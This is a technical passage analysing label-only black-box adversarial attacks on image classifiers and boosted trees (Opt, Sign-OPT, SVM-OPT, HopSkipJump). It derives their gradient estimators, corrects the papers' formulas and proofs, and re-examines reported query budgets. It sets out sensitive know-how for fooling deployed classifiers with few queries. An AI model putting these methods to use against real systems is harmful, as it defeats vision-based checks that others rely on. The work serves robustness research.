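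Rounding also limits the binary search. Two points 0.0001 apart on the same ray differ in about one number after rounding. Points 0.00001 apart round to the same image almost nine times out of ten, so the last few halvings often send the classifier an image it has already labeled. An attacker can avoid these repeat queries by storing the earlier labels.

Rounding affects attacks less when they take larger steps. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) describes an attack that uses the model's scores and a step size of 0.08 on CIFAR-10. Rounding the image after every update only slightly increased the attack's average distortion and number of queries. The Opt attack could use a larger β, but moving a typical pixel by a full level at a distance of 1 would take a β of about 0.2. At that size, the extra distance caused by slanting the ray can hide the slope. Measuring along both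 θ + βu and θ − βu cancels most of this error but doubles the number of evaluations in the gradient estimate.

Maho and colleagues found that black-box attacks gave better results when they rounded after every iteration than when they rounded only at the end. Rounding only at the end can undo a successful attack, because the rounded image may get the original label again. At a distortion of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, the average change per number is less than one pixel level. If the changes are normally distributed, about half of them round to zero, while rounding the others raises the total distortion to about 0.16. The tester should therefore query the rounded image before counting the attack as a success.

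## Using the sign of the derivative instead of its value

The Opt attack uses about 80% of its queries to measure distances along trial directions, yet on CIFAR-10 its gradient estimate is still off by more than 85°. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng et al., ICLR 2020) minimises the same boundary distance g(θ) but uses only one query per trial direction. The returned label shows whether the boundary is nearer or farther along the trial direction than along θ, which gives the sign of the derivative but not its size.

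### The sign query

The attacker has already measured g(θ). To test a trial direction θ + βu, the attacker queries the point at the old distance along the new ray:

x0 + g(θ) (θ + βu)/‖θ + βu‖.

If the model returns a wrong label, the new ray has already reached the adversarial region, so the boundary is nearer and the sign is −1. If it returns the original label, the sign is +1. In a targeted attack, the sign is −1 for the target label and +1 for every other label.

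In the two-pixel example, the direction (1, 1) reaches the boundary at 0.377. A query at that distance along (1.1, 1) returns "dog" because the boundary there is closer, at 0.372. A query at the same distance along (1, 1.1) returns "cat" because the boundary is farther away, at 0.384. These two queries show that a should rise faster than b.

If the classifier is deterministic, a wrong label proves that the new boundary distance is at most the distance just tested. The original label suggests that the new distance is longer but doesn't prove it, because the ray may have passed through a thin adversarial region before the test point.

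*RayS* uses a similar query to reject directions that are no improvement. Sign-OPT also learns from the failures. If moving θ along u makes the distance longer, a small move the opposite way usually makes it shorter. The gradient estimate combines both kinds of answer:

ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ sign(g(θ + βuᵢ) − g(θ)) uᵢ.

For the four random vectors in the earlier gradient example, the signs are −1, −1, −1 and +1. Multiplying each vector by its sign and averaging the results gives (−0.55, 0.55). By luck, this points exactly along the true gradient, (−0.089, 0.089). It is about six times as long as the gradient, and its length would be the same if the gradient were half as large.

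### The algorithm

Once it has a starting direction, Sign-OPT repeats three steps:

1. Send q = 200 sign queries and combine the answers into ĝ.
2. Choose a step size η with the same line search as the Opt attack, and move θ to θ − ηĝ.
3. Measure the new boundary distance by binary search.

The attack still needs binary search to evaluate the starting directions, run the line search and measure the distance along each new θ. That last distance is essential because the next 200 sign queries all use it. The printed pseudocode measures the distance along the old θ after the update, which must be a mistake. If the line search makes five full measurements of 13 queries each, and the one it selects also serves as the new g(θ), an iteration takes 265 queries, about 75% of which are sign queries.

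Cheng and colleagues chose 200 directions after tuning on a small set of examples. The number of directions did not affect the distortion the attack converged to. Using few directions slowed the attack because the estimates were noisy, while using many made each estimate take a long time.

### Why signs save queries

Ma and colleagues calculated how close the estimate comes to the true gradient when the q random directions are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. If γ is the cosine between the two, the average of its square is

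E[γ²] = (2(q − 1)/π + 1) / d.

Exact differences along the same directions give q/d.

The formula follows from writing bᵢ for the component of uᵢ along the gradient, with the gradient scaled to length 1. Multiplying each uᵢ by its sign makes every component positive, so their sum is Σ|bᵢ|. The sum of q perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √q, which gives

γ = (1/√q) Σᵢ |bᵢ|.

Squaring this produces q terms of the form bᵢ², which average 1/d, and q(q − 1) terms of the form |bᵢ||bⱼ|, which average 2/(πd). Adding them and dividing by q gives the result.

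When q is large, a sign therefore contributes about 2/π, or 64%, as much to the squared cosine as an exact difference, but it takes one query instead of c. The following table uses d = 3,072 and c = 13, and leaves out the measurement of g(θ), which both methods need.

| Queries | Exact differences | Cosine | Signs | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 10 | 0.06 | 130 | 0.16 |
| 260 | 20 | 0.08 | 260 | 0.23 |
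| 1,300 | 100 | 0.18 | 1,300 | 0.52 |
| 3,072 | 236 | 0.28 | 3,072 | 0.80 |
| 39,936 | 3,072 | 1.00 | | |

With 260 queries, signs give an estimate about 77° from the true gradient, compared with about 85° for exact differences. Exact differences become more accurate only after about 25,000 queries, when the sign method has no new perpendicular directions left to test, and no attack would use that many queries on one step. Signs would still give the better estimate if each distance evaluation took only two queries.

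The original Sign-OPT draws its directions independently, so they are only roughly perpendicular. This makes little difference when q is much smaller than d. With 260 independent directions, the cosine would be about 0.226 instead of 0.232.

The formula also helps explain the choice of 200 directions. The next table shows how many queries an attack needs on a flat boundary to reduce the distance from 2r to 1.2r, where r is the shortest distance. These counts hold if every sign is right, the attack always finds the best step, and each line search takes 65 queries.

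| Estimate | Queries per iteration | Iterations | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 exact differences | 325 | 138 | 44,850 |
| 20 signs | 85 | 211 | 17,935 |
| 100 signs | 165 | 43 | 7,095 |
| 200 signs | 265 | 22 | 5,830 |
| 400 signs | 465 | 11 | 5,115 |
| 1,000 signs | 1,065 | 4 | 4,260 |

With small groups of signs, the attack uses too many queries on line searches. Increasing the group size beyond 200 reduces the total only modestly, and the reduction would be smaller still on a real boundary, which bends, so the attack needs to update its gradient estimate as θ turns. Compared with 20 exact differences, 200 signs cut the total by a factor of 7.7, which agrees well with the reduction of 5 to 10 times that Cheng and colleagues report from experiments.

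### What the sign leaves out

A direction that shortens the distance a lot has the same weight in ĝ as one that barely shortens it. Random directions in high dimensions mostly have slopes of similar size, so equal weighting does limited harm. Ma and colleagues point out that equal weighting works less well when some directions are much better than the rest, which can happen when directions are taken from a surrogate model.

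Equal weights also limit the effect of outliers. One trial ray that narrowly misses the adversarial region can dominate the Opt attack's estimate, but in Sign-OPT it contributes only one of 200 equally weighted signs. Even if a ray never reaches the boundary, Sign-OPT uses only one query on it, whereas an exact measurement could take hundreds.

Using only the sign also discards the overall size of the gradient. The length of ĝ hardly changes as the attack approaches a minimum, so the attacker can't use it to decide when to stop or how far to move. With a fixed η, θ would keep jumping around the minimum, so Sign-OPT relies on its line search.

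Xu and colleagues recover the size of the gradient with one more distance evaluation. They scale the sum of the signed directions to length 1, measure the slope along it, and multiply the direction by that slope. The direction is no more accurate than before, but its length now reflects the gradient's size. With 200 signs and 3,072 dimensions, the result is on average 1/24 of the true gradient, so multiplying it by 24 gives an estimate that is right on average, which their momentum method needs.

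### When the sign is wrong

Ma and colleagues assume that β is small and the classifier deterministic, so that the sign of the change in distance matches the sign of the slope. In practice, β can be so large that the slant of the new ray lengthens the distance by more than u shortens it, and the sign query then gives +1 instead of −1. For a flat boundary, with d = 3,072 and u of length 1, the share of wrong signs depends on the angle φ between θ and the shortest path to the boundary.

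| Angle φ | Wrong signs, β = 0.005 | Wrong signs, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 3% | 0.6% |
| 30° | 9% | 2% |
| 10° | 28% | 6% |

Forgetting to scale u is worse here than in the Opt attack. If θ has length 1 but u has length √d, a β of 0.005 at 60° makes almost every sign +1. Exact differences would still contain some information, because they vary around the common increase, but 200 identical signs contain none, so ĝ becomes an average of 200 random vectors.

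An inaccurate g(θ) causes the opposite error. If the measured distance is slightly too long, each sign query checks a point beyond the old boundary, and some directions look better than they are. With r = 1, φ = 10° and β = 0.005, an error of 0.0001 is about six times the typical change in distance, so almost every sign is −1. But only one distance per iteration has to be this precise. Reducing τ from 0.0001 to 0.000001 adds seven queries to that measurement, whereas the Opt attack would also have to add seven to each of its 20 trial measurements.

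A tester can detect both problems by counting the signs, about half of which should be −1. With 200 directions, the share of −1s would rarely fall below 40% or rise above 60% by chance alone.

Sign queries tolerate random label errors fairly well. If each label has an independent 5% chance of being reversed, the expected cosine falls by only about 10%. The binary search for g(θ) is more vulnerable, because one wrong label there can shift the distance and corrupt all 200 signs that depend on it.

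### The same query in another optimiser

Cheng and colleagues also tried the sign query in ZO-SignSGD, an optimiser that Sijia Liu and colleagues designed for attacks on models that return scores. ZO-SignSGD estimates a gradient from random directions but keeps only the sign of each coordinate, so every entry of θ changes by the same amount. Cheng and colleagues tried one version that measured every difference by binary search and another that used sign queries.

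The attack needed fewer queries with sign queries than with binary search. The optimiser was otherwise the same, which supports the claim that the sign query itself saves queries. Cheng and colleagues plot the results but don't say how large the saving is.

Sign-OPT did better than either version. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its use of the magnitudes in u, which ZO-SignSGD discards. A rough calculation supports this explanation. When the estimate is very noisy and the gradient is spread over many coordinates, keeping only the signs of the estimate's coordinates multiplies its cosine with the gradient by √(2/π), or about 0.80. On a flat boundary, ZO-SignSGD would then need about 1.6 times as many sign queries to make the same progress.

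### SVM-OPT

Each sign also restricts where the gradient can point. If the distance grows along u, the gradient lies on the same side as u of the plane perpendicular to it. SVM-OPT, a variant from the same paper, looks for a vector z that agrees with all q signs. This is the problem that a support vector machine (SVM) solves when it separates two classes of points. Writing yᵢ for the signs, it is

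minimise ‖z‖² subject to yᵢ (z · uᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

(The paper prints the constraint as z · uᵢ ≥ yᵢ, which would not enforce the negative signs.) The attack then uses z in place of ĝ. It sends the same queries as Sign-OPT but must solve an optimisation problem at every iteration.

Cheng and colleagues expected z to be more accurate, but found the two attacks "remarkably similar" in every setting. This is because the attacks are identical when the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Each constraint then applies to the component of z along one direction, and the shortest z that meets them all has components equal to the signs. So z = Σ yᵢuᵢ, which is q times ĝ. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions are close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.018 between any two, so the SVM can correct very little.

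Newer results sometimes show a larger gap. In a targeted attack on a vision transformer, Ma and colleagues found that SVM-OPT's mean distortion after 20,000 queries was 25% higher than Sign-OPT's. SVM-OPT therefore doesn't seem worth the extra computation.

### Sign-OPT's convergence bound

Cheng and colleagues prove a bound for Sign-OPT under three assumptions. The gradient of g changes at a limited rate L, its size never exceeds some constant σ, and the noise in the estimates has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. With a suitable step size and β, the expected size of the gradient after T iterations is then of order

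√(d/T) + d/√q.

(The last line of the proof has d/T as the first term, but the steps before it lead to √(d/T).)

The first term shrinks as the attack continues, but the second depends only on the number of directions per iteration, so running the attack longer doesn't reduce it. For CIFAR-10 with q = 200, d/√q is about 217, and reducing it to 1 would take more than nine million directions per iteration. The proof multiplies this term by σ, so at the settings Cheng and colleagues used, the bound allows gradients hundreds of times larger than σ, which the second assumption already rules out. The bound for the Opt attack has no such term.

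This limit comes from the method of proof. The proof estimates how often each coordinate of the gradient estimate has the right sign, and with 200 directions in 3,072 dimensions, most coordinates are little better than a coin toss. But a step can shorten the distance even when many coordinates are wrong. If the directions are perpendicular and the sign queries answer correctly, γ is never negative, and the best step against ĝ lowers g by at least γ²‖∇g‖²/(2L). The total decrease can't exceed the starting distance g(θ₀). Averaged over T iterations, the expected squared size of the gradient is therefore at most

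2L · g(θ₀) · d / (T · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)).

This does go to zero as T grows. It depends on the signs staying correct, so β and τ have to shrink along with the gradient. It also assumes that g is smooth, which is no safer here than for the Opt attack.

### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use label signs in a different place. Their attack keeps a point on the boundary instead of a direction, and sends queries around that point. One iteration has three parts:

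1. Starting from an adversarial point, run a binary search towards x0 to find a point x_t close to the boundary.
2. Query B points x_t + δu, where each u is a random vector of length 1. Give each u a weight of +1 if its label is adversarial and −1 otherwise, and average the results.
3. Move x_t along this average, starting with a step of ‖x_t − x0‖/√t at iteration t and halving it until the new point is adversarial.

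The average points roughly straight across the boundary into the adversarial region. Moving that way lets the next binary search get closer to x0. B, the number of labels used per estimate, starts at 100 and grows with √t, so it reaches 500 by iteration 25. The attacker can save time by sending these queries together, as with the 200 sign queries in Sign-OPT. A binary search has to wait for each label before choosing the next point.

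Chen and colleagues prove that the average direction becomes correct as δ approaches zero, and that δ should shrink in proportion to 1/d. They set δ to the distance from x0 divided by d. The binary search has to be even more precise, with a relative tolerance of d^(−3/2). For CIFAR-10, the search takes 18 halvings.

At that tolerance, x_t can still be far enough inside the adversarial region to unbalance the labels. In the worst case on a flat boundary, 84% of the nearby points would be adversarial, and the uncorrected estimate's cosine would be about 61% of what it is exactly on the boundary. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average of the B weights from each weight before combining the vectors, which raises this to about 83%. The published Sign-OPT estimator has no such correction, although an inaccurate g(θ) unbalances its signs in the same way. Adding one would require no extra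 queries.

The two estimates differ mainly in what u can change. Sign-OPT's test points are all at the same distance from x0, so their labels depend only on how θ turns. HopSkipJump's test points can also be nearer to x0 or farther away. Near the best direction, the ray meets the boundary almost head-on, and the labels then mostly reflect this movement along the ray, which doesn't help the attack turn θ. On a flat boundary, with the same number of labels, the useful part of HopSkipJump's estimate is sin φ times that of Sign-OPT's, which is 87% at 60° and 17% at 10°. The growth of B partly makes up for this. HopSkipJump's labels also remain easy to measure near the minimum, whereas Sign-OPT needs ever smaller values of β and τ.

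This fits what Cheng and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, where the two attacks needed similar numbers of queries overall. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and sometimes reached a smaller distortion. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a larger variance in HopSkipJump's estimate, which uses one function value where Sign-OPT's uses two. That seems doubtful, because both attacks reduce each random vector to a single label and add the vectors with weights of about +1 or −1.

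The theory behind HopSkipJump is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues prove that the attack converges to a point where the ray meets the boundary at a right angle, but only for a version that uses the true gradient. The proof also requires steps that shrink faster than 1/√t, while the attack starts each search for a step size at that rate.

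## Query budgets compared with other label-only attacks

Cheng and colleagues claim in their 2019 paper that the Opt attack needs "3-4 times less queries" than earlier attacks to reach similar or smaller distortion. Their results support this on handwritten digits, but the saving is much smaller on photographs. Two later papers ran the same attacks and got conflicting results on whether Opt or Boundary Attack is better.

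For the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues picked 100 random images from each validation set and allowed each attack up to a million queries per image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used a network design from Carlini and Wagner with four convolutional layers, which classified 99.5% and 82.5% of the test images correctly. On ImageNet they used a pretrained ResNet-50 with 76.15% accuracy. They ran Boundary Attack with the parameters in Foolbox, a public library of attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has full access to the model, served as a reference for how small the distortion could get. These results are now mostly of historical interest, since researchers who improved ray search in 2025 compared their attacks with Sign-OPT.

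### L2 results with and without a target

The next table gives the average distortion of the untargeted attacks, with the average number of queries in brackets, for runs that stopped at different points.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, shorter run | 1.122 (60,293) | 0.158 (123,879) | 5.98 (123,407) |
| Boundary Attack, longer run | 1.109 (143,357) | 0.150 (220,144) | 3.77 (260,797) |
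| Opt, short run | 1.188 (22,940) | 0.205 (40,941) | 6.98 (71,100) |
| Opt, medium run | 1.049 (51,683) | 0.163 (77,327) | 4.71 (127,086) |
| Opt, long run | 1.011 (126,486) | 0.145 (133,662) | 3.11 (237,342) |
| Carlini-Wagner, full access | 0.992 | 0.101 | 1.94 |

The Opt attack reached a smaller distortion than Boundary Attack on all three datasets and used fewer queries. Random search did far worse, finding an adversarial example within a distortion of 1.0 for only 2% of MNIST images after trying 300,000 random directions per image.

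Opt's final distortion was 2% larger than the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST, 43% larger on CIFAR-10 and 61% larger on ImageNet. Cheng and colleagues call the first two gaps slight, but 43% seems too large for that description. They do correct an earlier impression that labels are almost as useful as full access to the model. Brendel and colleagues had found Boundary Attack about as good as the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has full access, but they had run the Carlini-Wagner attack with a single value of the trade-off weight w. When Cheng and colleagues searched for the best w for each image, the Carlini-Wagner attack did clearly better.

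For targeted attacks, the target was always the next class in the list, so a 4 had to be classified as a 5, and a 9 as a 0.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, short run | 2.316 (30,103) | 0.285 (55,552) |
| Boundary Attack, medium run | 2.005 (58,508) | 0.221 (140,572) |
| Boundary Attack, long run | 1.867 (192,018) | 0.212 (316,791) |
| Opt, short run | 1.852 (46,248) | 0.276 (61,869) |
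| Opt, medium run | 1.774 (57,741) | 0.237 (141,437) |
| Opt, long run | 1.711 (73,293) | 0.230 (186,753) |
| Carlini-Wagner, full access | 1.418 | 0.190 |

On MNIST, even Opt's shortest run beat Boundary Attack's longest. On CIFAR-10 the two started out level, but Boundary Attack ended ahead.

### Three to four times fewer queries?

A fair test of the claim is to count the queries Opt needed to match Boundary Attack's final distortion. This count can be estimated from the published results in two ways. The first takes the query count of the earliest Opt result with equal or lower distortion, which overstates Opt's queries because that result is usually better than necessary. The second interpolates linearly between neighbouring Opt results.

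| Test | Boundary Attack's queries | Opt's first result at least as good | Ratio | Opt's queries, interpolated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 143,357 | 51,683 | 2.8 | 39,000 | 3.6 |
| MNIST, targeted | 192,018 | 46,248 | 4.2 | | |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 220,144 | 133,662 | 1.6 | 117,000 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 316,791 | never | | | |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 260,797 | 237,342 | 1.1 | 192,000 | 1.4 |

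The claim therefore holds only for MNIST. Elsewhere in the paper, Cheng and colleagues describe a nearly twofold speed-up, based on a plot of distortion against queries. That number describes the untargeted CIFAR-10 result better, but it still overstates the speed-up on ImageNet.

Even on MNIST, the query ratio depends on the distortion at which the attacks are compared. Boundary Attack's last 83,000 queries on untargeted MNIST reduced the distortion by just 1.2%, so a comparison at its final distortion includes many queries that made little difference. At the distortion of Boundary Attack's shorter run, the interpolated ratio is only 1.6 on MNIST and 1.3 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

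On targeted CIFAR-10, however, Boundary Attack needed fewer queries to match Opt's final distortion of 0.230: about 129,000 by interpolation, compared with 186,753 for Opt. Opt does better on the medians. Its median distortion was 0.202 after a median of 158,438 queries, compared with 0.196 after 314,839 for Boundary Attack. That is 3% more distortion for about half the queries, so the experiment could support either attack.

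### Limiting the largest pixel change

The comparison with Limited Attack used the L∞ norm and 50 random ImageNet images. The model was Inception-v3, with an accuracy of 77.45%, and all attacks were targeted. An attack succeeded if it changed no pixel value by more than the limit.

| Limit | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Opt | 100% | 167,080 | 119,925 |
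| 0.30 | Limited Attack | 100% | 436,561 | 295,918 |
| 0.15 | Opt | 90% | 310,952 | 183,217 |
| 0.15 | Limited Attack | 50% | 896,558 | 981,272 |

At a limit of 0.30, Opt used 2.6 times fewer queries on average. This is the cleanest result in the paper, because both attacks succeeded on every image and had to meet the same limit. (A limit of 0.30 is very loose for a photograph, however, as it lets every pixel value change by almost a third of its range.)

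The averages at 0.15 are harder to interpret because some runs failed. Cheng and colleagues don't explain how they counted failed runs, but Limited Attack's median is just under the cap of one million queries, as we would expect if half its runs failed and each failure counted as a million. If so, the successful runs averaged about 793,000 queries for Limited Attack and 234,000 for Opt. The true gap is probably larger, because the failed runs would have needed more queries to succeed, and nobody knows how many. Even with 50 images, the difference in success rates, 90% against 50%, is too large to be due to chance.

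### Decision trees

Cheng and colleagues also attacked two sets of gradient-boosted trees, which they trained with LightGBM. One classified MNIST digits with 100 trees of up to 100 leaves each and was 98.09% accurate. The other used 255 trees of up to 500 leaves each to separate two kinds of particle collision in the HIGGS dataset. Its AUC was 0.8457, so it scored a random positive example higher than a random negative one about 85% of the time.

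| Model | Short run | Medium run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS trees | 0.346 (4,229) | 0.218 (11,139) | 0.170 (29,598) |
| MNIST trees | 0.611 (5,125) | 0.558 (11,858) | 0.551 (32,230) |

The MNIST trees were much easier to fool than the neural network, even though they were highly accurate on ordinary digits. About 5,000 queries were enough to get within 11% of the trees' final distortion, which was little more than half of the network's 1.011.

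The HIGGS result is harder to judge. Cheng and colleagues describe the changes to the trees' inputs as imperceptible, but people don't judge collision records by eye as they do pictures. The paper also doesn't give the scale of the measurements, so a distortion of 0.17 could be small or large depending on how much the values normally vary.

The attack also improved more slowly on HIGGS than the number of dimensions would suggest. Each collision has only 28 measurements, so an average over 20 random directions should point within about 50° of the true gradient. On a flat boundary, ten iterations of 325 queries each, or 3,250 in total, would get very close to the minimum. But the distortion still fell by 22% after the first 11,139 queries, probably because hundreds of trees divide the input space into many small boxes, so the attack repeatedly reaches a new flat side or corner.

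The Opt paper tests no other attack on these trees, so although Opt works on them with 30,000 queries, we can't tell whether that is efficient. Chen and colleagues compared two other label-only attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, on a different tree model, a random forest that classifies MNIST digits after turning every pixel black or white. With the cut-off at 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median distortion of 3 after 3,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. They didn't test Opt.

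Lowering the cut-off made the forest much easier for HopSkipJump to fool. When Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1, about 96% of HopSkipJump's examples were within a distortion of 3 after 1,000 queries. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so with a cut-off of 0.1 an attacker can turn a black pixel white by raising it by about 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, over 91% of pixels need a change of at least 0.4 to flip. A tree trained on raw pixels can also split at very low values, which may partly explain why the boosted trees were so fragile.

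### The comparison in the Sign-OPT paper

When Cheng and colleagues introduced Sign-OPT, they compared it with both older attacks on the same network designs, using 100 random images per dataset. They also included Guessing Smart, a 2018 attack by Thomas Brunner and colleagues that improves Boundary Attack by favouring changes that are likely to work. One of Guessing Smart's three sources of guidance is a surrogate model, which Cheng and colleagues switched off to keep the comparison fair.

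The table gives the mean distortion of the untargeted attacks, followed by the success rate. An attack succeeded on an image if it brought the distortion below 1.5 on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 or 3.0 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | Guessing Smart | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4,000 | 4.24 (1.0%) | 3.65 (3%) | 1.74 (41%) | 1.54 (46%) |
| MNIST, 8,000 | 4.24 (1.0%) | 2.41 (18%) | 1.69 (42%) | 1.18 (84%) |
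| MNIST, 14,000 | 2.13 (16.3%) | 1.76 (36%) | 1.68 (43%) | 1.09 (94%) |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 3.12 (2.3%) | 0.77 (37%) | 0.29 (75%) | 0.26 (73%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8,000 | 2.84 (7.6%) | 0.43 (53%) | 0.25 (80%) | 0.16 (90%) |
| CIFAR-10, 12,000 | 0.78 (29.2%) | 0.33 (61%) | 0.24 (80%) | 0.13 (95%) |
| ImageNet, 4,000 | 209.63 (0%) | 83.85 (2%) | 16.69 (12%) | 23.19 (8%) |
| ImageNet, 30,000 | 17.40 (16.6%) | 16.77 (14%) | 13.27 (12%) | 2.99 (50%) |
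| ImageNet, 160,000 | 4.62 (41.6%) | 4.27 (34%) | 12.88 (12%) | 1.21 (90%) |

Sign-OPT is clearly the best of the four attacks at the larger budgets. Guessing Smart does well at small budgets but barely improves with more queries. On ImageNet, its success rate is 12% at every budget.

Opt has a lower mean distortion than Boundary Attack in every row. The gap is large on CIFAR-10 but small on ImageNet, where Boundary Attack has the higher success rate at 30,000 and 160,000 queries.

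These figures also allow a check on the claim that Sign-OPT needs 5 to 10 times fewer queries, because some of its distortions almost match those in the original Opt paper.

| Dataset | Sign-OPT | Opt, from its own paper | Ratio of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.18 at 8,000 | 1.19 at 22,940 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 at 8,000 | 0.16 at 77,327 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet | 2.99 at 30,000 | 3.11 at 237,342 | 7.9 |

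The two papers used different random samples of images, so the ratios are approximate, but they support the claim on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On untargeted MNIST, the reduction in queries is closer to threefold. It is larger on targeted MNIST, where Sign-OPT needed about 12,000 queries to reach a distortion of 1.51, the average for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the other label-only attacks needed more than 120,000.

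### The comparison in the HopSkipJump paper

Chen and colleagues tested smaller budgets on more images and models. They used 1,000 correctly classified images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 100 from ImageNet. They capped each attack at 25,000 queries, partly to save computing time and partly because they considered this the practical range. Google's image-recognition service then allowed 1,800 requests per minute, so 25,000 queries would take 14 minutes. At that rate, Opt's longest ImageNet runs, which averaged 237,342 queries, would take more than two hours per image.

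Each cell below gives the median L2 distortion for HopSkipJump, Opt and Boundary Attack, in that order.

| Test | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 2.46 / 6.79 / 6.14 | 1.67 / 3.76 / 5.45 | 1.48 / 2.07 / 1.50 |
| MNIST, targeted | 3.26 / 4.84 / 5.41 | 2.24 / 3.90 / 5.38 | 1.96 / 2.49 / 1.98 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, untargeted | 0.56 / 2.07 / 2.78 | 0.21 / 0.77 / 2.34 | 0.13 / 0.29 / 0.27 |
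| CIFAR-10, ResNet, targeted | 2.53 / 8.21 / 7.83 | 0.41 / 4.76 / 5.91 | 0.21 / 1.06 / 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet, untargeted | 0.48 / 1.78 / 2.57 | 0.18 / 0.67 / 2.12 | 0.12 / 0.28 / 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet, targeted | 1.75 / 7.65 / 7.70 | 0.34 / 3.47 / 5.33 | 0.19 / 0.78 / 0.35 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, untargeted | 0.20 / 1.20 / 1.34 | 0.08 / 0.41 / 1.12 | 0.06 / 0.14 / 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, targeted | 6.12 / 12.43 / 9.30 | 0.92 / 8.34 / 7.40 | 0.29 / 4.06 / 1.61 |
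| CIFAR-100, DenseNet, untargeted | 0.25 / 1.22 / 1.47 | 0.11 / 0.34 / 1.23 | 0.08 / 0.13 / 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet, targeted | 5.10 / 11.72 / 8.83 | 0.75 / 8.22 / 6.76 | 0.26 / 2.89 / 0.91 |
| ImageNet, ResNet, untargeted | 9.75 / 33.60 / 36.86 | 2.30 / 13.91 / 31.95 | 0.84 / 5.26 / 2.71 |
| ImageNet, ResNet, targeted | 71.99 / 84.38 / 87.49 | 38.79 / 71.83 / 82.91 | 10.95 / 53.78 / 40.92 |

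HopSkipJump wins every comparison, by a very large margin at small budgets. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 test on ResNet, its median perturbation after 1,000 queries was 0.559, equivalent to changing each pixel value by less than 3 of its 255 levels. Opt's median was 2.07, equivalent to more than 9 levels.

Whether Opt or Boundary Attack does better depends on the budget. Opt is ahead in 8 of the 12 tests at 1,000 queries and in 10 at 5,000, but behind in all 12 at 20,000. Boundary Attack improves little for several thousand queries, then sharply. It follows the same pattern on CIFAR-10 in the Sign-OPT paper, where its distortion falls from 2.84 at 8,000 queries to 0.78 at 12,000. Opt is still ahead at 12,000, with a distortion of 0.33. Both papers could be right about CIFAR-10 if Boundary Attack overtakes Opt somewhere between 12,000 and 20,000 queries.

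That can't explain the ImageNet results. Chen and colleagues report a median of 2.71 for Boundary Attack after 20,000 queries, so more than half of the images were below 3.0. In the Sign-OPT paper, the same attack brought only 16.6% of images below 3.0 after 30,000 queries. In the Opt paper, its median was 2.79 after about 261,000 queries, 13 times as many as Chen and colleagues used to reach a slightly lower median.

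Chen and colleagues also tested the L∞ norm. After 20,000 queries, Opt did worse than Boundary Attack in 11 of 12 tests. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 test on ResNet, the median L∞ distortion (the largest change to any pixel) was 0.073 for Opt, 0.019 for Boundary Attack and 0.005 for HopSkipJump. Opt's result is surprising because Boundary Attack minimises L2 distortion, not L∞. One possible reason is that Opt's smoothed L∞ objective can't improve further once every pixel change is within a chosen limit. Chen and colleagues don't say which limit they set, and comparing the smallest L∞ distortions may have measured something Opt wasn't minimising.

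Their ImageNet comparison with the full-access Carlini-Wagner attack sets untargeted HopSkipJump against a targeted attack, which is harder. They report that untargeted HopSkipJump came close to Carlini-Wagner's L2 distortion of 0.96 within 10,000 to 15,000 queries. Targeted HopSkipJump was still at 10.95 after 20,000 queries, more than 11 times as far from the original image.

Against defended MNIST models, HopSkipJump did about as well as attacks that use gradients. Defensive distillation offered almost no protection: the attack succeeded within an L∞ limit of 0.3 on 86% of images after 1,000 queries and on 99% after 50,000. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly, worked far better. At the same limit, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images after 50,000 queries, and BIM, a simple iterative attack with full access to the model, succeeded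 on 7.4%. Chen and colleagues multiply the model's normal accuracy by one minus the success rate to get its accuracy under attack, which is 87.58% for HopSkipJump.

### Checking a reported budget

A query count means little without the distortion the attack achieved. A label-only attack has an adversarial example as soon as it finds a starting image with a wrong label, so the 100% success rates for the L2 attacks in the Opt paper were guaranteed. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, Mahmood and colleagues (2021) write that an attack called SurFree can create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer, but that figure doesn't measure how visible the change is. They also complain that papers on new attacks often omit comparisons with other current attacks, and note that the paper on qFool, another label-only attack, reports no overall success rate.

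The choice of metric can change which attack ranks higher. At 160,000 queries on ImageNet, Opt had the lower mean distortion in the Sign-OPT paper, but Boundary Attack brought more images below a distortion of 3.0. This can happen if Boundary Attack does well on many images and very badly on a few, because the bad results raise the mean but each counts as only one failure in the success rate. Opt's ImageNet results are also uneven, with a final mean of 3.11 and a median of 2.07. The success rate is the right measure of how many images an attacker could alter without anyone noticing, provided that the tester sets the threshold beforehand. Reporting the success rate at several thresholds, as Chen and colleagues do, is safer.

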